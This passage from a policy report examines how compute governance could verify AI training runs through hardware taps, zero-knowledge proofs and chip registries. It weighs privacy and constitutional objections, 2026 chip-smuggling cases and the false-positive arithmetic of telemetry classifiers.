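Training a frontier model from scratch is much more demanding. Baker and his co-authors had reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that the developer's extra cost could instead be 2 to 10 percent. Much of the saving comes from proving random samples of the work:

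1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor chooses a step and some random numbers from its results.
4. The developer repeats that step and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the registered procedure and match the hashes.

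The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting chips. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 contains none of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

The developer could also declare a limit, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, before training. Each proof would then include a running total and show that it was still below the limit. This would provide an independent check on the EU's threshold, which currently has none. The auditor would learn nothing about the model's design except its number of layers and approximate size. This is unusual. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training normally make the training procedure public, even though it is often a trade secret.

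Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimate on a $100 million run for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of the extra $2 million to $10 million comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and the order affects the rounding. Fixing the order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in a test with a much smaller model on eight H100s. The other costs were calculated rather than measured. A typical set of challenges would add about $326,000, or 0.33 percent. It would include only ten complete steps out of 100,000, because proving one step takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

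Storage capacity limits which steps an auditor can choose. Saving the weights for the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, but at about one second per step, that covers less than two minutes of training. To answer questions about earlier steps, the developer would have to save far more data or repeat the training from an older checkpoint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass. Nobody has done this in a chip's own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. They accept that they would have to redesign the system if it can't be done. They also expect at least 100 random hardware errors in a run of this size, so their auditors, like Cankaya's, would have difficulty telling faults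 from cheating.

The design also doesn't yet cover much current practice, including reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even a prototype that worked perfectly in 2029 might therefore not apply to that year's most capable models.

### Comparing the three designs

The table lists what each design would require. The costs aren't directly comparable because Cankaya's target is a share of the hardware's price, while the estimate for zero-knowledge proofs is a share of the cost of one training run.

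| | Shavit: snapshots and transcripts | Cankaya: taps and repeated work | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has to trust | The chip's firmware, physical inspections, a complete list of chips and a shared cluster | The inspector's own computers, simple optical parts and the security of the building | The mathematics, a public checking program and the network taps |
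| What the inspector learns | Hashes, basic facts about the run, and a pass or fail | Hashes and an agreed verdict | Hashes, declared limits, proofs, and the model's approximate size |
| Cost | No overall estimate; about 232 inspectors to find a 10²⁵ FLOP run anywhere | Target of under 10 percent of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1 percent | Estimated at 2 to 10 percent of the cost of training |
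| Readiness | No secure test for transcripts in 2023 | Many parts exist, but not the whole system | Proof of concept around mid-2029 if research goes well |

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in how the other side handles private data, but they still need the hardware taps, because without them a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. None of the three methods can detect a run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

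Developers could start on part of this now by publishing hashed transcripts of their large training runs and helping each other check them, as Shavit suggests. All three designs assume that someone can reliably repeat segments of a frontier run, and these checks would test that assumption. They wouldn't show that a company had declared all its runs.

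## Privacy and civil-liberties objections

To find training runs that a company hasn't reported, a regulator needs information from machines whose owners may not want to give it. Programmers, lawyers and judges have argued about that kind of access for decades, in disputes over copy protection, encryption and police searches. Most of those disputes concerned personal computers and phones, so the arguments don't always apply to AI data centres.

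Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, concede that badly designed schemes could endanger privacy and concentrate power.

### What a list of programs gives away

A list of running programs can expose a person's private life even if it includes none of their documents. A laptop might run the app for a glucose monitor, a political party's canvassing tool and Tor Browser, which hides the websites its user visits. An official who saw only those names could guess that the owner has diabetes, supports the party and wants to keep some reading private. Recording when each program starts would reveal more. If a civil servant's laptop starts Tor Browser minutes before a newspaper receives a leaked file, the report could help identify the newspaper's source.

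The Court of Justice of the European Union used similar reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court held that such data, taken together, could allow very precise conclusions about people's habits, movements and social contacts.

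In a data centre, the secrets at risk are more often commercial. A rival with detailed readings from a developer's chips could learn when the developer's largest training run began, how many chips it used and how often it failed, and might then guess when the model would be ready. A government archive of such readings from every leading developer would also be an obvious target for spies.

Trade secret laws offer some protection. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the trade secrets they receive confidential. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. Monsanto had given the government research data on its pesticides. The court found that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing data it had legally promised to keep confidential, but not if the company knew when it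 submitted the data that the government might disclose it. A reporting law would therefore need to state clearly what the government may do with the data it collects. Neither the AI Act's confidentiality rule nor a right to compensation would undo the damage if someone stole that data.

The best reply is that a regulator of AI compute rarely needs program names. It can ask for measurements that don't include content, such as power draw or chip-hours. This would protect the privacy of the laptop owner in the example. NVIDIA's agent already reports on chips and does not appear to list processes.

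Device readings can be revealing even when they exclude the content of a computation. Workload classification works because power and memory use show what kind of job a chip is doing. An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), after the city installed household electricity meters that took a reading every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the readings was a search because they showed what was happening inside people's homes. It allowed the programme because the city wasn't collecting the readings to prosecute anyone, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change its conclusion.

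How much the readings reveal depends heavily on how often the machine takes them. For a hospital's three-day training job, nine readings a second from each of eight chips would produce about 18.7 million numbers. Someone could probably infer from them when the hospital was training its model and when it paused. A single total of 576 chip-hours, which is all a regulator needs to rule the job out, would reveal almost nothing.

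### Computers that obey someone else

Some critics would object even if a report revealed nothing sensitive, because the machine would be used against its owner. Richard Stallman founded the free software movement, which holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), he asks who a computer should take its orders from. He was writing about "trusted computing", the plan for personal computers that produced the TPM, which he called "treacherous computing".

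Stallman is concerned about keys that a computer's owner can't read. If a program can use such a key to prove which software the computer is running, other people can refuse to deal with anyone who has changed that software. The owner can still remove a feature that spies on or restricts them, but the computer may then stop working with their bank, employer or old files. He also warns that the terms can change once people depend on a program.

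In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, predicted that trusted computing would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He compared the servers behind the system to a single bank or law firm that everyone had to use. He argued that whoever ran the servers could be pressed to serve other purposes, such as deleting a document that a court had found defamatory.

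In a 2015 postscript, Stallman judged that the TPMs then in PCs had failed as a means of remote attestation and weren't dangerous. By 2022, he thought a newer version was a real threat. His example is Google's check that an Android phone is running an official version of the system. Some banking apps rely on this check and won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, even though the phone's owner chose to install it.

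Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, explains why he expects attempts to restrict computers to end in spying. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner, was speaking at a hackers' conference. He starts with two requests that a lawmaker might receive:

1. Ban hands-free phones from cars. This is feasible, because a car without the phone is still a car.
2. Redesign the wheel so that bank robbers can't use it to escape. This is hopeless, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works only for honest people.

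Doctorow thinks nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one, though lawmakers tend to treat a forbidden program as a feature that a manufacturer can remove. The nearest substitute is a computer that can run everything but has hidden software watching for the forbidden program. He cites Sony, which put such software on six million music CDs. The software watched for attempts to copy the music and made the operating system misreport which processes were running.

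A hospital's fine-tuning and a forbidden training run use the same arithmetic, so no chip could do one and be physically incapable of the other. Enforcing a ban on certain training runs therefore requires something that monitors what the chip is doing. Doctorow concludes that owners must be able to examine the processes on their machines and stop the ones they don't want. Owners might be able to examine a compulsory reporting agent, but they would not be allowed to stop it.

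In *Trusted Computing* (2003), Seth Schoen, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, judges attestation by whether the person checking a device has the same interests as its owner. If so, attestation can help the owner, for instance by revealing that a virus has changed their software. It harms the owner when the person checking wants to dictate which software the owner uses.

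Schoen proposes a remedy called Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically at the computer make it attest to any software they chose, including software it wasn't running. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still detect intruders. But the override would prevent some uses that depend on trusting a machine while distrusting its owner, such as stopping cheats in online games.

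Checking reports on AI compute is another such use. With Owner Override, the Malaysian operator could attest that it was running NVIDIA's original agent while running a modified version that left 700 chips out of its reports. The regulator needs attestation that the owner can't falsify, which is the feature Schoen would remove, so they can't both have what they want on the same machine.

Defenders of device reports can reply that a data centre isn't a personal computer. Governments already require some business equipment to keep records that its owner can't change. European law, for example, requires most heavy lorries to carry a sealed tachograph, which records speed and driving time so that inspectors can check that drivers get enough rest. Few people think the haulage company should be able to override it. Schoen himself doesn't object to a company controlling the computers its employees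 use, because the company owns them.

Comparing device-level reporting to a tachograph, which records a truck's speed and driving time, is a good reply to privacy objections when the device is a meter that counts chip-hours. The comparison is weaker for a software agent running on the host because, unlike a tachograph, an agent with enough access could read private documents, such as a hospital's letters.

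Publishing the agent's source code, as NVIDIA does, helps with that problem. But if a regulator also uses attestation to reject modified versions, owners can read the code without being able to change what runs. For Stallman, being able to read the code is only half of what makes software free. Schoen points out that a manufacturer could also build security hardware differently from its published design and hide a channel in it that leaks secrets. A host program's source code wouldn't reveal that channel.

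Verification comes closest to meeting Schoen's test when the owner initiates it, because the owner then decides what to prove and to whom. An AI company might attest its servers to reassure customers, or publish hashed transcripts to show that it had kept a promise. The weakness for a regulator is that an owner with something to hide won't volunteer. Schoen also doubts that such arrangements stay voluntary, because businesses can make life difficult for anyone who refuses. NVIDIA's agent is no longer voluntary for some cloud companies.

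### Channels that acquire new uses

Owners who accept what their devices report now may still worry about what the devices will report later. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) developed this argument against client-side scanning, in which software searches a person's phone or computer for forbidden material and reports what it finds. Its 14 authors are specialists in computer security and cryptography.

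Abelson and colleagues were responding partly to Apple's August 2021 plan for iPhones to compare photos with a list of fingerprints of known child-abuse images before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage. Apple had limited the plan to one kind of crime, published technical details, and let users avoid the scan by turning off photo backups. Abelson and colleagues credit Apple with using some of its best people on the design but still consider it unsafe. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

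Critics' main objection to Apple's plan to scan phones for known child-abuse images is that only policy limits the search. A government could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list, such as photos of the Tiananmen protests. A software update could extend the scan from pictures to text, or from photos awaiting upload to everything on the phone. Users couldn't check the list, because publishing child-abuse images is illegal. Someone could also tamper with the list by getting an abuse image added that had been altered to have the same fingerprint as an innocent picture. The scanner would then report the innocent picture.

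Critics object that scanning makes devices less secure. A scanner built into the operating system could have access to every app, so anyone who exploited a flaw in it might gain the same access. Attackers could also get in through the servers that update the scanner. A reporting program on an AI host has similar weaknesses, since many machines run the same program and accept updates from the same source.

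Abelson and colleagues don't reject all automatic monitoring. They give examples of devices with built-in limits, such as a speed camera that catches only speeding drivers in one place, or a photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes. Some proposals for AI chips are closer to these devices than to a scanner. A limit on the network speed between groups of chips can't read anybody's files, and neither can a meter that counts clock cycles. The objection is much stronger against software on the host, because its publisher could later add a function that collects program names.

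Abelson and colleagues ask whether people use a system as a private space, so the distinction between a phone and a data centre doesn't settle whether it deserves privacy. A file server at home qualifies, and storage rented in the cloud might too. By that standard, a patients' association that keeps its members' messages on a rented server has as strong a claim to privacy as someone with a laptop.

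Reuel and colleagues list monitoring tools for AI chips among the problems worth solving, but describe such tools as dual-use. A government could use them to learn about the private development of the largest models, or to "unreasonably surveil individuals" who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. They call for careful management. Technical limits could also help, such as requiring several parties to sign any change to the rules, as in the FlexHEG design. That would make it harder to expand monitoring quietly, but it wouldn't stop an expansion that all the parties wanted.

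### Three mandates for ordinary devices

Governments have tried at least three times to put compulsory software on ordinary people's devices. These programs show what can happen after such an order, although none of them involved AI chips.

In May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered manufacturers to supply a program called Green Dam with every new PC sold in the country from 1 July. The government described it as a filter to protect children from pornography. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A programming error let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

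Computer users in China protested, and American officials complained that the order broke trade rules. The ministry postponed it on 30 June, the day before the deadline. In August the minister said individual buyers wouldn't have to use Green Dam, though it would stay in schools, internet cafés and other public places. Abelson and colleagues describe the program as compulsory on all PCs from 2009, but the general requirement never took effect.

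The second program, Jingwang Weishi ("web-cleansing guard"), did become compulsory for many people. In July 2017, Radio Free Asia and other outlets reported that authorities in part of Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had told residents to install it on their Android phones. Police checked phones in the street, and people without the app reportedly risked up to ten days in detention. Researchers working with the US-government-funded Open Technology Fund analysed the app in 2018 and found that it recorded identifying details about the phone, checked stored files against a list of digital fingerprints and told users to delete any that matched. It sent its reports unencrypted, so others on the network could read them.

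India's attempt was the shortest. On 1 December 2025, Reuters reported that the government had privately told phone makers to install its Sanchar Saathi app on all new phones within 90 days and to make sure users couldn't disable it. The app helps people block stolen phones and report fraud, and millions had already installed it by choice. Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected, and Reuters reported that Apple didn't plan to comply. The telecoms minister then said that users could delete the app. On 3 December the government withdrew the order, saying it was no longer needed because so many people were installing the app voluntarily.

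Green Dam and Jingwang Weishi support the warning of Abelson and colleagues, because both searched for more than their official purpose suggested and put users' security at risk. Sanchar Saathi doesn't show this, because the order ended before anyone could see how the government would use the app. Public resistance stopped the orders for ordinary buyers within weeks in China and within days in India. The order in Xinjiang lasted because police were willing to search people in the street. A government that wanted reports from every home computer might need similar methods, but to get them from data centres it would deal with companies whose addresses it already knew.

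### From governing chips to mass surveillance

The fourth objection is that a scheme confined to data centres will eventually spread beyond them. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and oppose "nonproliferation", or policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

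One argument is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of training, so more and smaller sites can do it. As that happens, watching data centres becomes less practical, and a government that still wanted to prevent dangerous training would need what the argument's proponents call "increasingly draconian measures".

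These critics would rather have governments prepare for the harm that AI might cause. For biological weapons, they favour controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. They also support whistleblower protection and transparency rules for developers, so they don't oppose all reporting. A developer's report on a large training run fits their programme much better than permanent monitoring of the chips.

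In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three signs that a government is going beyond ordinary regulation:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that it expects, without evidence that the harm has occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It uses emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal legislative process.

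Compulsory device reports would usually show the first sign, since their purpose is to prevent future harm. They would show the second whenever they covered bystanders such as the hospital. The third depends on how the duty is created. The 2023 US reporting duty came from an executive order, while the Chip Security Act went through congressional committees. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on chips "modest", which suggests that they might tolerate a narrow duty to report large clusters. They want supporters of stronger measures to state clearly how far they would go.

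Critics also compare such reporting to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government limited exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for itself, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive-branch decisions eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a fair warning about restricting a useful technology too early, but it applies less well to large clusters of chips because they can't be copied and shared online as software can.

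Adam Thierer reaches a similar conclusion from a more free-market position in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. He rejects global bans and mass surveillance as "unworkable and unwise". He expects most countries to refuse to stop developing AI while their rivals continue, and he argues that a worldwide regulator might create new dangers by blocking useful inventions or making governments more hostile to each other. He prefers constant communication between countries, professional standards and other voluntary measures, but accepts precautionary rules for some uses of AI, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

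High thresholds are the usual answer. A duty that starts at 100,000 H100s affects a few companies and no households.

Whether thresholds have to fall as training gets cheaper depends on the government's aim. If it wants to know what the leading developers are doing, it can keep watching the largest clusters and raise the threshold as they grow. If it wants to stop anyone in the world from ever training a model above a certain level of ability, it has to watch smaller machines each year or restrict research, as the MIRI researchers propose. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive against the second aim but much less so against the first.

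### European limits on access to computers

Courts have ruled on how far governments may go in several similar cases, though none directly concerns AI chips. The closest European precedent is a February 2008 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a North Rhine-Westphalia law that let the state's intelligence service secretly break into computers. The court recognised a new basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, which it derived from the general right of personality.

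This right covers systems that can hold so much personal data that access would reveal a great deal about someone's life. The court named PCs and mobile phones with many functions as examples. It excluded systems with data about only one narrow area of life, such as the electronic controls of household appliances. Authorities may secretly enter a protected system only if facts point to a concrete danger to something exceptionally important, such as a person's life. In principle, they also need a judge's order.

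A compulsory agent that openly reported every program on every home computer would be less intrusive than a secret break-in, but it would be very difficult to justify under this ruling because it would affect millions of people who were not suspected of anything. A data centre's operator has a weaker claim, because the right protects personality, which a company does not have in the same sense. The centre's customers may have a stronger claim, because the right belongs to people who use a system as their own, and the court extended it to those who do so through equipment that somebody else controls.

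EU court rulings limit when governments can require records to be kept on everyone. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice held that member states may not order the general and indiscriminate retention of communications data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such orders for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to its national security, provided a court or independent body can review them.

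These cases concern phone and internet records, but the same basic rights to privacy and data protection would apply to a permanent record of the software on everyone's computers. A government might answer that dangerous AI threatens national security. Under the 2020 ruling, it would have to show that the threat was genuine and either present or foreseeable, and it couldn't make the measure permanent. A monthly total of chip-hours for each large data centre differs because it needn't contain information about any person.

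### American limits on searches and compulsory reports

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applies it much more strictly to homes than to industrial sites, even when officials stay outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), it allowed officials to photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane without a warrant. *Dow Chemical* would probably help an inspector who measured a data centre's heat from outside, but *Kyllo* would apply if the inspector did the same to a private house.

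Records that a company holds about its customers usually have little Fourth Amendment protection, because the customers have shared the information with the company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of these records from a suspect's phone companies, and the court held that they generally needed a warrant because such records can give a detailed picture of a person's life. A detailed history of the programs run on someone's home computer could be just as revealing, but a hospital's cloud bill showing that it used eight chips for three days looks much more like an ordinary business record.

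*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) protects the company that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The hotels accepted that they had to keep registers, but the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A cloud company could use this ruling against a law that let officials read its servers' logs at any time. The protection is weaker in a "closely regulated" industry, but by 2015 the court had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard.

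Regular reports to the government are easier to defend. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Those rules resemble a compute threshold with know-your-customer checks. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

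The electronic logging devices that American law requires in most long-distance lorries are a precedent for reporting by a device. They connect to the engine and automatically record driving time and location. A federal appeals court rejected an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the government hadn't dealt properly with the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. Drivers challenged the later version as an unreasonable search, but the same court upheld it in 2016 because trucking is a heavily regulated industry and the records serve road safety. A rule for AI chips would be easier to defend in court if it addressed misuse from the start. It would also help if Congress first made large-scale AI computing a regulated industry.

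The First Amendment limits what the government can force people to say. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products or services, so a requirement to report chip numbers or FLOP would probably survive. A requirement to report opinions is harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined things like hate speech and extremism. A developer could make a similar argument against having to state how dangerous its model is.

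The government also needs a good reason to collect sensitive lists from everyone in advance. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities send the state the names of their major donors. Tens of thousands of charities had to comply, although California rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. The state had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 confidential filings on its website. A register of everyone's political or religious software would face the same objection.

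Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, goes further than the courts in protecting the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. The state may restrict these only where demonstrably necessary for a compelling government interest, and the restriction must be narrow. Lawmakers elsewhere, including in New Hampshire, have taken up the idea. Montana's law may not cover reporting, since an owner who files a report can still use the computer as before. A duty to switch off chips after an unconvincing report would be a much clearer restriction. A state law can't block a valid federal one, so the Montana act wouldn't protect a data centre there from export controls or the Chip Security Act.

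The table gives the likely result of applying each of these limits to device reports. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are predictions.

| Legal limit | Home computer | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| German right to the integrity of IT systems | Very hard to justify without a concrete danger | Weak protection for the operator, more for people who use a server as their own |
| EU rulings on data retention | Would probably rule out a permanent program list from everyone | Little effect on totals that don't identify anyone |
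| *Carpenter* | Officials would probably need a warrant for a detailed history | Bills and usage totals probably remain ordinary business records |
| *Patel* | Written for businesses; a search of a home normally needs a warrant anyway | The operator needs a chance to challenge demands for its records |
| First Amendment | A list of political or religious software would need a strong justification | Plain facts are probably allowed, compulsory opinions probably not |
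| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Protects lawful use against the state, but perhaps not against a reporting duty | The same |

A hospital that trains AI on rented chips is a mixed case, because it is an organisation using industrial equipment, but the information it processes is some of the most private people have. Reporting its chip-hours would involve no patient's data. Inspecting its training transcript could involve thousands of patients' letters. EU data-protection law allows the use of health data only on specific legal grounds and with safeguards, so the inspection rules would have to provide both.

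## Enforcing reports across many machines

An official can enforce a reporting duty on one server by visiting the data centre, reading the serial numbers on the chips and asking the owner about anything odd. Nobody can do this for a million servers, so the official has to rely on a list of machines and an automatic check. At that scale, a small gap in the list can hide a whole training run, and a low error rate in the check can produce thousands of false accusations.

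### Chips that nobody has enrolled

A chip sends reports only after somebody enrols it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service covers a little over 100,000 GPUs. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold worldwide had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. Even if every enrolled GPU were a Blackwell chip, with the capacity of about two and a half H100s, the service would cover less than 2 percent of that total.

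Epoch AI estimated its figure from companies' accounts, their public statements and analysts' estimates of sales, so it can't show how many of the chips still work or where they are. Ownership is clearer for the largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own well over half of the total, so a regulator could reach most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with those five.

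Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that even if most chips stay easy to track, enough untracked ones could undermine a limit on training. If 1 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate went missing, the loss would equal 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days at 40 percent utilisation.

Smuggling might account for a gap of that size. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Barnett adds that governments could also create gaps by stockpiling chips before an agreement takes effect or by keeping inspectors out of military data centres.

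### Registries and physical counts

A chip registry would give the regulator a list that doesn't depend on enrolment. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory. Buyer and seller would both confirm every later sale, so a seller couldn't get rid of a chip on paper by naming a buyer who never received it. Owners would also report chips that they had scrapped or lost. The regulator could then compare the registry with a count:

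Unexplained chips = chips registered to the owner − chips found − chips reported scrapped or lost

The operator in Malaysia reports only 700 H100s through its agent. If the registry shows that suppliers delivered 1,400, the regulator can see a discrepancy that the agent's reports alone could not reveal, and has a reason to ask about the other 700.

Scher and Thiergart give several reasons for tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. Few companies make the chips, a secret data centre may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training will let developers spread training across many sites. Barnett expects chips that companies have already sold to be considerably harder to trace than new ones.

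To detect missing chips, an inspector should draw serial numbers at random from the registry and ask the owner to produce those chips. Picking servers inside the data centre would sample only the chips that are still there. If the owner has secretly sold 1 percent of a large stock, asking for 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance that at least one of them is missing, by the same arithmetic as Shavit's inspections. Each chip should also prove its identity by signing a fresh random number with its built-in key, since a label is much easier to copy than a key.

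### The smuggling cases of 2026

Smugglers may already have tried copying servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors described an intermediary company in South-East Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million worth went on to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors (Exame, 2026). These allegations are unproven. A good replica would pass a physical count, and perhaps a check of the labels, but it couldn't produce a valid signature.

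Serial numbers were more useful in another case. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had legally sent the rack to Malaysia as a sample in late 2025, with the export permits and a signed agreement that it wouldn't go to restricted destinations. Gigabyte's records identified the customer only after the rack had turned up in China.

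The Malaysian government was in a worse position than Gigabyte. It admitted that it had no specific law to stop companies from re-exporting the chips, and its trade minister urged NVIDIA to disclose its Malaysian buyers. A regulator that doesn't know who bought the chips can't tell who has failed to report.

A third case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about $2 billion of NVIDIA hardware into South-East Asia. NVIDIA certified it as an official partner in November 2023. According to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, the vetting covered Megaspeed's engineering ability, customers, financing, land and power supply. The following year, Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of a project in Shanghai and presented it as its own largest data centre. Several governments are investigating, but none has charged Megaspeed so far, and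 the company denies wrongdoing.

Physical checks didn't settle the matter. Jensen Huang testified to Congress that NVIDIA staff visited a data centre in Malaysia, and that the company suspended shipments to Megaspeed after somebody refused to let them open certain boxes (Business Today, *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*). The supply continued even after that. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites import records, found by Bloomberg, that are dated after NVIDIA says it cut Megaspeed off.

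Huang's description of the supply chain suggests how this could happen. NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which build them into complete systems and sell those to data centres. NVIDIA requires its direct customers to follow the export rules, but knows very little about what happens after that. A company that NVIDIA won't supply may still find a seller further down the chain.

Huang told the Senate that NVIDIA had found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips it sent to Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). He also conceded that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Both statements could be true if NVIDIA's checks missed the diversion. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026),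 Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, because some had reportedly appeared in Shanghai. Even an honest count shows only where the chips were on the day of the count.

Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have found the smuggled chips either. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch's judgement that the software "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". A smuggler has no reason to install the agent. If the chips had been reporting before they were smuggled, the dashboard might show that they had stopped, but chips also stop reporting when they break or the network fails. Suppose 5 percent of 100,000 chips stop reporting for ordinary reasons each year. An official would have to ask about roughly 14 more chips every day. Tom's Hardware notes that the software can only observe, so NVIDIA couldn't use it to switch off a smuggled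 chip even if it found one.

In a single case, prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, that would be more than 7,300 chips. The firm at the centre of the Huang controversy has announced an audit of all its restricted GPUs. The result will be much more convincing if the auditors start from the suppliers' lists of serial numbers instead of the firm's own.

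### Ten violations and 3,060 false alarms

With enrolled chips, the regulator's problem is too many suspects. Suppose ten of 100,000 chips are breaking a rule, and the regulator checks every chip once with Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, which had a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. At those rates, the classifier would probably flag all ten, but it would also flag about 3,060 compliant chips.

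Correct flags = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

False flags = 99,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,060

Share of flags that are correct = 10 ÷ 3,070 ≈ 0.3%

An official who investigated a randomly chosen flagged chip would have about a 1 in 310 chance of finding a violation. The classifier is just as accurate as before, but only one chip in 10,000 is breaking the rule in this example, whereas training made up more than half of the recordings in its tests. If 1,000 chips were breaking the rule, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

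The 0.3 percent figure is also too high, because the calculation assumes that no other chip is training anything. If 10,000 of the chips were training models legally, like the hospital's, the classifier would flag about 9,890 of them, and the share of flags that identified a violation would fall below 0.1 percent.

A regulator could check each chip several times and investigate only those that the classifier flags every time. The table shows how much this helps if errors are independent, meaning that a false flag in one check doesn't make another more likely. It also shows the effect if a third of the false flags come from chips that the classifier gets wrong every time.

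| Checks, all of which must flag the chip | False flags, independent errors | Correct share | False flags, a third recurring | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,060 | 0.3% | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 94 | 9% | 1,062 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 77% | 1,021 | 0.9% |

Three checks are enough to make most flags correct if errors are independent, but if the same errors recur, the third check adds almost nothing, and even thirty checks would help little. Recurring errors are quite likely because a chip usually does the same kind of work for hours. If the classifier mistakes reading long prompts for training at nine o'clock, it will probably make the same mistake at noon. It may also miss a violation repeatedly, since a disguise that works once may work every time.

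The regulator also has to be careful how it combines the checks. The classifier needs only half a minute of readings, so it can check a chip 120 times in an hour. If the regulator investigated every chip that was flagged even once, and errors were independent, it would investigate about 98 percent of compliant chips within an hour.

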